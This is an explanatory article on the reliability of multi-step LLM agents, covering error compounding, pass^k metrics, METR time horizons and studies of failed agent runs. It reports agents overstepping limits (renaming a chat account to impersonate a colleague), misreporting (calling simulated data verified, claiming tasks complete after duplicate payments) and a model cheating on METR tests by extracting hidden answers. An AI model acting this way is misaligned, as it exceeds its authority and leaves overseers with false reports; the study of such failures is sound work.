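# Reliability and Validation of Multi-Step LLM Agents

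## What is a multi-step LLM agent, and what does it mean to validate one?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can explain how to change a flight but can't make the change. A multi-step LLM agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can request actions in other computer systems, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers build such agents to repair software, search for information and handle customer service requests. Validating an agent means establishing that it serves the people who will rely on it, under the conditions where they will use it. An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most of its long tasks, because small errors accumulate over a run. Many of the usual methods for testing software also don't work well for agents.

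### The agent loop

A run starts from a goal, for example a passenger's message asking for a later flight. The model reads the goal and a list of tools, which are functions it may request, such as a flight search or a database write. It responds with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it. Software executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software halts the run at a preset limit. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* treats these observations as crucial because they are the agent's only check on whether its plan is working. One action and its result make up a step. The full sequence of states, actions and observations in a run is its trajectory.

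An agent's model reaches databases and other outside systems only through the harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's context, executes its tool calls, keeps state and enforces limits. In the loop Xu (2026) describes in *AI Agent Systems*, the model proposes an action and a verifier checks it before the harness carries it out and updates the agent's memory. Xu also advises developers to evaluate the agent as a system and not as a model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for that advice in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found 25 in which a content filter had blocked a model call and the harness had then printed a final answer that no model had produced, so scoring those answers would not have measured the model's work.

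### An airline agent in eight steps

The following example is invented. An airline runs an agent that changes bookings. A passenger holds a €220 ticket for Friday evening and wants a €160 seat on Saturday morning instead. The fare carries a €25 change fee, so the airline owes the passenger €35. A good run looks like this:

1. Identify the customer.
2. Fetch the booking.
3. Read the fare rules.
4. Search for flights.
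5. Compute the price difference.
6. Get the passenger's confirmation.
7. Write the change to the booking.
8. Issue the refund.

Only the last two are state-changing actions, meaning they alter something outside the agent's context. A mistake in the refund costs money, whereas a mistake in the flight search wastes only a moment.

A developer could hard-code these steps in this order. Anthropic's guide calls that design a workflow, in which the model and its tools follow predefined code paths. In an agent, the model directs its own process. It may search for flights before it reads the fare rules, skip the rules altogether, or start again because the passenger has mentioned a second traveller. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and reserves agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or hard-code a path. By that standard, the eight steps above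 might well suit a workflow. The case for an agent is that passengers seldom give information in the order of the list.

Tests of an agent can only sample what it might do, because the agent chooses its own steps. A tester can list the branches in a conventional program's code and write a case for each, but an agent's code is mostly a loop, and the branching happens inside the model. The airline version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, offers 13 tools. A run of eight tool calls can therefore take any of 13⁸, or about 816 million, sequences of tool names, before counting differences in the arguments or the passenger's wording. Most of those sequences are absurd, but no document separates the sensible ones from the rest. A path that passed a test also may not recur. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and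 colleagues, 2026) points out that execution paths vary between runs and that a change to a prompt, a model or a tool interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, has separate terms for the cause, the symptom and the damage when a run goes wrong, all of which people tend to call "errors". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

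Suppose the airline's fare-rules tool still holds last year's page, on which changes are free. That page is a fault, which stays dormant until a request uses it. The agent reads the page in step 3, and its context then contains an error, a change fee of €0. The failure occurs in step 8, when the agent refunds €60 instead of €35. If the model had looked up the fee again from a current source before the refund, it would have corrected the error before anyone outside the system could notice. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system.

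The words "judge to be" matter more for agents than for older systems because investigators are more likely to disagree about what caused a failure. One may blame the stale page, another the model for failing to account for the page's date, and a third the developer for not requiring a date check. Wang and colleagues therefore call a fault a *candidate* cause.

### Finishing, complying and stopping safely

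Whether a run has failed depends on the agent's specification, which has to cover more than the final result. Wang and colleagues divide it into four parts: the outcome that should hold at the end, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. An agent completes the task if the outcome holds in the final state. It does so within policy if every action was also authorised and the conditions held throughout. It terminates safely if it stops or hands over to a person in a way the specification allows.

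An agent can complete the task and still break the policy. An airline agent that skips step 6 and moves the passenger to Saturday without asking leaves behind exactly the same database as an agent that asked. *τ-bench* can still give this run full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares the final database with an annotated goal and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information, but doesn't check that the user confirmed the change.

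Sometimes the correct outcome is a refusal. One passenger in *τ-bench* wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, so the agent has to decline and suggest cancelling and rebooking. In other cases, the agent can't complete the task. If the pricing service is down, for example, the agent should pass the case to a member of staff, which is safe but leaves the passenger on the wrong flight. An agent that handed over every case would be safe but useless, so a single success rate cannot measure both safety and usefulness.

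### Verification and validation

Avižienis and colleagues define verification as checking whether a system adheres to given properties, and validation as checking the specification itself. Engineers often use "validation" more broadly, to mean checking whether the system and its specification together serve the intended use. The distinction between verification and validation follows from the definition of failure, because a service can fail either by departing from its specification or by following a specification that described the wrong thing.

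The airline's written rule might say to charge the change fee whenever a passenger asks for a different flight. If a passenger asks for one because the airline has moved her departure by five hours, the agent would charge her €25. Verification would find no error, because the agent followed the rule, and more tests derived from the same rule wouldn't find one either. Someone has to compare the rule with what the airline owes its passengers, which is part of writing specifications before anyone builds the agent.

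Benchmarks have the same problem. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports results on the *τ-bench* airline tasks, some of which had errors in their annotated answers. An agent built on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, succeeded in 42% of attempts across all the tasks and in 55% when the faulty tasks were excluded. The scores are now dated, but they show that errors in the answer key can shift a result by 13 points without any change to the agent.

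### One success, any success, every success

Since the same request can lead to different trajectories, one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Three measures account for this variation. The simplest, pass@1, is the average success rate of a single attempt. Programmers who generate code with language models often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

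Take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at a given task, with independent attempts. Its pass@1 is 80%. For eight attempts,

- pass@8 = 1 − 0.2⁸ ≈ 99.9997%
- pass^8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

The same agent looks nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on which measure is used. The exponent counts whole attempts, not the eight steps within each one. The pass@k measure makes sense when something can pick out the good attempt afterwards, as unit tests do for code. It doesn't suit an agent that issues airline refunds, because the airline can't issue eight refunds and keep only the correct one.

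To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs it n times, counts c successes, and computes C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The formula is valid only if earlier trials don't affect later ones. In the airline case, the tester must restore the original booking before each trial, because changing an already changed booking is a different task.

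Published values of pass^k are averages over many tasks, so raising the average success rate to the power k gives misleading values. The table compares the GPT-4o agent's measured airline results, from *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, with the values expected if every task had the same 42.4% chance of success.

| k | Measured pass^k | 0.424 to the power k |
|---|---|---|
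| 1 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 23.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.4% |

The measured figures fall much more slowly, as expected if the agent handles some tasks almost every time and others almost never. An agent that averages 80% over a set of tasks could therefore have a pass^8 anywhere between 17% and 80%. Even with a pass^8 of 80%, the airline should not be too reassured. If eight passengers bring requests drawn at random from that set, the chance that all eight get the right result is still 17%, because some of them will probably bring tasks the agent cannot do.

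### Where agents strain the classical methods

Dependable computing also offers established remedies, such as retries, integrity checks and checkpoints (saved states a system can return to). Wang and colleagues identify three problems that agents pose for these remedies.

When a conventional program gets no reply to a request, it resends the identical message with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise the repeat and ignore it. When an LLM agent retries, its model writes the message again and may word it differently. If the harness derives the key from the text, "refund of fare difference" and "fare difference refund" produce different keys, and the passenger may receive €35 twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that restart from a checkpoint. The servers treat the reworded requests as new, which can cause duplicate payments.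 In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents in a simulated set of services and found duplicates in 4% of episodes even when every write accepted a key. In every episode with duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

Stored data can be wrong even when it is intact. If an agent saved the note "change fee: €0" in step 3 from last year's page, a checksum can confirm that the note hasn't changed since then, but it can't detect that the page was old. An agent that summarizes its own notes may also turn "not checked" into "verified" without corrupting any files.

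Finally, an agent's actions affect services it does not control. Returning the airline agent to its state before step 8 does not bring the money back. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent was told to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", wrote to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

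Checking whether a write took effect before retrying it prevents duplicates only if the effect is already visible. In Li's simulation, when the strongest models were told to perform each action exactly once, they checked before retrying. They duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes when it had gone through but its confirmation was lost, and in 56% when the original request was still in transit and the check found nothing. Across all episodes with a duplicated effect, agents reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so an agent's final message is poor evidence that its run succeeded.

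## How do small errors at each step turn into failed tasks?

The simplest model of a long task is a chain that fails if any link fails. Suppose a task needs n steps. The agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened at the steps before, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

An airline agent with a per-step accuracy of 95% would get all eight steps right in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of bookings, so about one passenger in three would have a problem. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 92%. To get 99% of bookings right, the agent would need 99.87% accuracy per step. Longer tasks fail more often at the same per-step accuracy. Wang and colleagues, who use the formula as a baseline, calculate that an agent with 99% per-step accuracy is more likely to fail than succeed once a task reaches 69 steps.

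The formula also works in reverse. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this equation to show how quickly H grows as p approaches 1.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
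|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it raises the length at 50% success from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look stalled while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially. As the right-hand column shows, requiring 99% success instead of 50% cuts the length by a factor of 69, whatever the per-step accuracy.

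### The half-life of an agent

Counting the steps in a task is awkward when agents choose their own steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in time instead. He used data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the task length at which the agent's chance of success falls to a given level. Task length here is the time a skilled person needs, however long the agent takes.

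Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, no matter how far it has got. A constant hazard rate of this kind makes success decay like a radioactive isotope:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The way the work is divided into steps doesn't affect these odds, because the risk of failure in an hour is the same whether the hour contains six subtasks or sixty.

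The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. In METR's data, Ord found a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had tested at the time, and considered that close enough given the noise. The prediction is less accurate for later agents.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Ratio |
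|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts that tracked METR's results. The first three rows use METR's original task suite, and the last uses its larger successor. All of these horizons are uncertain. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval for the 50% horizon of under two hours to 21 hours. Even so, the half-life greatly overestimates the length of the tasks that Opus 4.5 could complete four times out of five, giving 93 minutes when the measured figure is 27.

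### Why the 80% horizons fall short

Part of the gap comes from the way METR estimates its horizons. In an analysis from March 2026, METR (2026) explains that each agent attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and that a logistic curve then relates success to task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so for a given h, a shallower curve gives a lower 80% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. Agents do fail some of them, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

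METR measured the size of this effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the results were strictly better. The ratio rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22, much closer to Ord's 0.32. A separate mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026, had made all the curves too shallow, and it affects the first three rows of the table. Noise in the task lengths also makes the curves too shallow. METR estimates that a fifth of individual human timings are off by more than a factor of three, and its rough correction for the noise gives Opus 4.6 a ratio of about 0.17.

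Differences in difficulty between tasks would produce a gap even if the measurements were perfect. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Each group follows Ord's formula exactly. Across all its tasks, however, the agent has a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, because the hard tasks lower the 80% horizon and the easy ones raise the 50% horizon.

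Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of constant hazard by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the hazard rate rise (k above 1) or fall (k below 1) during a task. He found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result and revised his view in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for the people METR timed. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 falls from 93 minutes to 44, which closes much but not all of the gap. A k of about 0.48 would close the rest, but the fitted value for Opus 4.5 was similar to those of other agents, which Ord found puzzling.

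The hazard rate can fall even if agents don't become more careful as they work. In the example with two groups of tasks, the hazard within each group never changes, but most of the runs still going after several hours are on easy tasks, so the average hazard declines. Ord pointed out this possibility in his original paper, and Hamilton acknowledges that METR's data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty. The human figures are ambiguous too. People succeeded at over 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would have predicted about 6%. They may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine people of different ability.

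The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, such as 99%. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the language models. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimates. So we can't work out from a 50% horizon how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

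### What newer measurements add

METR's larger suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks instead of 170, and twice as many tasks that take people at least eight hours. With this suite, the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. The strongest agents have since exceeded the range that the suite can measure reliably. METR regards horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length.

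Scoring has also become harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs where the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. If so, no single half-life could describe an agent across both kinds of work.

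According to OpenAI figures cited in a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of success, the second figure would be about 21%. This is only a rough check, because longer tasks aren't simply shorter ones done twice and OpenAI's staff choose which work to hand over. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

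### Ten models on short and long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied the effect of task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, one with a plain agent loop and one that added a notepad. The study completed 23,392 runs.

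With the plain loop, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The decline varied greatly by type of work. On a score that gives partial credit, software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, web research fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues convincingly attribute this variation to the number of tool calls. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. In pⁿ, n is the number of steps, and human time is a poor measure of it when the agent can process a whole file at once.

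Khanal and colleagues also claim that success declines faster than pⁿ predicts. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four times the length of a short one, they predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. Other models in the study show a different pattern under the same calculation.

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks (fourth power) | Measured on long tasks |
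|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. Only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse, and the result for Qwen3 30B depends on the assumption that long tasks are four times as long as short ones. Short tasks take people at most five minutes and long ones at least 30, so the factor is at least six. A factor of six gives a prediction of 0.758⁶, or 19%, slightly below what the model achieved. The study shows that longer tasks fail more often, but it doesn't show that success rates fall faster with task length than independent errors would predict.

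Success on short tasks was also a poor guide to success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B differed by about one percentage point on short tasks. On very long tasks they differed by about 20 points, with Llama succeeding 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%. A developer who extrapolated from p measured on short tasks would have expected nearly the same result from both.

All ten models have open weights, and the study includes none of the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which Khanal and colleagues expect to be more reliable. Their harness limited how much text a model could read in a run and stopped runs that kept repeating a call, so some failures on long tasks may reflect those limits. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over many steps.

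### Errors cluster, and agents repair them

The baseline assumes that steps are independent, which is wrong in at least two ways. Errors tend to cluster, and a run can succeed despite an error.

SWE-agent, an early system for repairing software, illustrates both. Wang and colleagues cite its results with GPT-4, a 2023 model. The agent eventually succeeded in 90.5% of its attempts to edit a file, but after a failed edit its chance of eventual success dropped to 57.2%. If both figures describe the same set of edits, about 22% of first attempts failed, and the agent recovered from more than half of those failures. Without recovery, its success rate would have been about 78%.

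Difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and the second, so the drop after a failure doesn't prove that one bad edit causes another. Better evidence comes from comparing runs of the same model on the same task. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, in which a tool call that departed from the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. In a controlled experiment, Sinha and colleagues also found that a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains some.

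For a given average accuracy, this kind of clustering can leave more runs free of errors than pⁿ suggests, because the mistakes fall in fewer runs. Khanal and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from it that long tasks must fail more often. Take two airline agents that handle eight-step bookings and get 95% of their steps right on average. One makes its mistakes at random and handles 66% of bookings without an error. The other gets every step wrong in one booking out of 20 and handles the remaining 95% without an error. A developer who raises the average per-step accuracy from the second agent's logs to the eighth power would therefore greatly underestimate how many bookings it handles without an error.

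The exact probability that a run contains no errors is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that every earlier step was correct. What the agent does after its first mistake does not affect this product. The true figure can fall below pⁿ only if accuracy declines even in runs that have had no errors so far, perhaps because the later steps are harder or the context has grown long. Errors that make further errors more likely reduce the agent's chances of recovery, which pⁿ does not account for.

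### What recovery is worth

Wang and colleagues add recovery with a three-state model. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one that hasn't yet caused a failure, and failed if the damage is irreversible. At each step, the run moves between these states with fixed probabilities.

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
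| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier example of the outdated fare page, the run becomes contaminated when the agent notes the €0 fee, clean again if the agent corrects the note, and failed if the wrong refund goes out. If r is zero, the chance of ending clean after n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is the original baseline with p = 1 − q.

A short argument gives the long-run hazard rate, the chance that a run which has survived so far fails at the next step. When q is small compared with r and b, the run is clean most of the time, and errors enter at a rate of about q per step. After an error enters, recovery and failure compete to end the contaminated period. Failure wins in a share b/(b + r) of cases. The hazard rate is therefore roughly

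q × b / (b + r)

In Wang and colleagues' illustration, q is 0.03 and b is 0.05. Without recovery, the formula gives a hazard rate of 0.03. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, the rate falls to 0.005. Over 100 steps, the chance of avoiding failure rises from about 11% to 64%. An agent with no recovery would need to raise its per-step accuracy from 97% to about 99.5% to do as well. These numbers are invented, and nobody has used this model to estimate q, r and b for a real agent, but they show that a moderate ability to notice and fix mistakes can reduce failures as much as preventing more than four-fifths of those mistakes.

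Recovery helps less when errors do damage quickly. If b is much larger than r, nearly every error becomes a failure before the agent can fix it, and the hazard rate stays close to q. If r is much larger than b, doubling r halves the hazard rate, just as halving q would. Lowering b also reduces the hazard rate. Delaying a payment, for example, gives the agent more chances to find a mistake before the money is sent.

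The same reasoning applies to dividing a long task into short ones, because every part still has to succeed. Khanal and colleagues estimate that division would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on very long tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on short ones. But if each part succeeds 92.9% of the time, independently and with no checks between parts, a task with two parts would succeed 86% of the time and one with five parts 69%. Dividing the task helps if the harness can detect a failed part and rerun it, which amounts to a higher r.

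Suppose that in the eight-step booking, per-step accuracy is 95%, each later step has a 50% chance of repairing an error, and b is again 0.05. The agent then finishes with no unrepaired errors 89% of the time, compared with 66% without recovery. Without recovery, it would need 98.6% per-step accuracy to do as well. About four in ten of the remaining failed runs come from errors at the last step (the refund, in the airline's case), which no later step can repair.

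## Where do errors enter a run, and why do they go uncorrected?

In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, an agent had to copy a code repository before starting a server, and it needed Alex Turner to tell it where to find the repository. Instead of looking for Alex in the directory, the agent used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then addressed its question to Alex but sent it to somebody else, waited 81 turns for a reply, and had copied nothing when the run ended.

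Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename the account, which the task gave the agent no authority to do. The misdirected message then left a false belief in the agent's context that Alex had received the question. Two observations showed evidence of the mistake, but the agent never reacted to them. Renaming an account and sending a message are both ordinary operations, and the damage came from combining them. The benchmark's own paper describes the agent renaming another user in what appears to be the same incident, so people can disagree even about a run with a complete log.

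### Where the faults entered

To see how typical this pattern is, Wang and colleagues examined failed runs from two public collections. Most came from Who&When, a set of 184 runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. In each run, a team of agents tries to answer a question, often by searching the web. Fifty-eight of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. The other 126 come from teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each question.

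The study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, the annotator read the whole trajectory and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

| What went wrong first | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or tool argument | 25 | 26% |
| Observation misread or dropped | 10 | 11% |
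| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

Faults usually entered early in the Who&When runs. The median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in the agents' knowledge of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed.

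In several runs, an agent passed a tool a crude invented value, such as the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled question or a different one, so the agents that produced the answer never received the original.

The overall shares depend on the mix of systems. Inventions started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures in the sample but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures, so the overall figure of 26% wouldn't apply to a different mix.

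### Evidence that the agents didn't use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), some observation or message contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 41 of these runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These two groups make up 88% of the runs that contained such evidence. The airline agent would likewise fail to act on evidence if it fetched a booking listing a €25 change fee and then calculated the refund with the €0 from last year's page.

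An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the bad state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. For instance, Magentic-One's orchestrator often noticed that the team was in a loop, but the loop soon came back in a different form.

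The sample partly explains why no response worked. Every run had failed, and the annotator recorded a fault that had led to the failure, so an error that the agents had fully repaired couldn't appear as the main fault. In 11 runs, the fault that Wang and colleagues identified came later than the mistake that human experts had marked as decisive, and in most of those runs the agents had corrected that earlier mistake. The study therefore gives a good picture of how runs fail, but it can't show how often agents overlook or correct errors in general.

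The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. If the airline's instructions wrongly told the agent to charge a fee when the airline had moved the flight, returning the agent to step 3 would produce the same wrong charge. In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to state that several agents shared. Nobody restarted these runs, though, and agents vary between attempts, so some might have made a better decision the second time.

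The study is also limited because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators on these records. They did compare the starting point of each fault with the human labels in Who&When, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. *MASIF* (2026) gives some reason for caution about model annotators. Its researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label implicit failures in 1,828 runs, then had two people audit 45 of them. The auditors found 21 more failures, but only five of those were found by both, so human annotators can miss a lot as well.

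The tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, so the results don't cover damage to outside systems, such as a wrong refund. The annotator also judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence would have reached the error in 74% of runs, more than any other control, but Wang and colleagues didn't re-run any agent with such a checker.

### How coding agents go wrong

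*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines successful runs as well as failed ones, all by agents that work through a computer's command line. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests only the final state. Seven models, three harnesses and 89 tasks gave 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. A model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. Their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

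For each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, the point of "lock-in" after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The decisive error came about a quarter of the way through the run, which fits the early onset that Wang and colleagues found in a different kind of task. The chance to fix it was often brief. The median gap between the error and lock-in within a run was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap. (Subtracting the medians in the table overstates the gap because they come from separate distributions.) In the three-state recovery model, this would correspond to contaminated runs that soon become irreversible. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps, and lock-in is judged in hindsight,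 so a better agent might have recovered later.

One run with GPT-5 shows how an error can stay hidden. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to record its changes outside a repository.

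Zhao and colleagues classed the decisive error in 58% of the failed runs as epistemic, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that it needed to avoid the error. A lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the environment for 9%. The most common single cause, at 31%, was a false premise. For example, one agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means that a program for running commands as an administrator is missing, but concluded that it lacked permission to create the required directory and built it somewhere else. Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness. In Wang and colleagues' sample, misread observations and wrong decisions despite adequate information add up to a similar share, 53%, although the two sets of categories don't match exactly.

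Agents often correct their errors. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because they counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. Recovery never becomes impossible in a successful run, so those agents had the whole run to respond.

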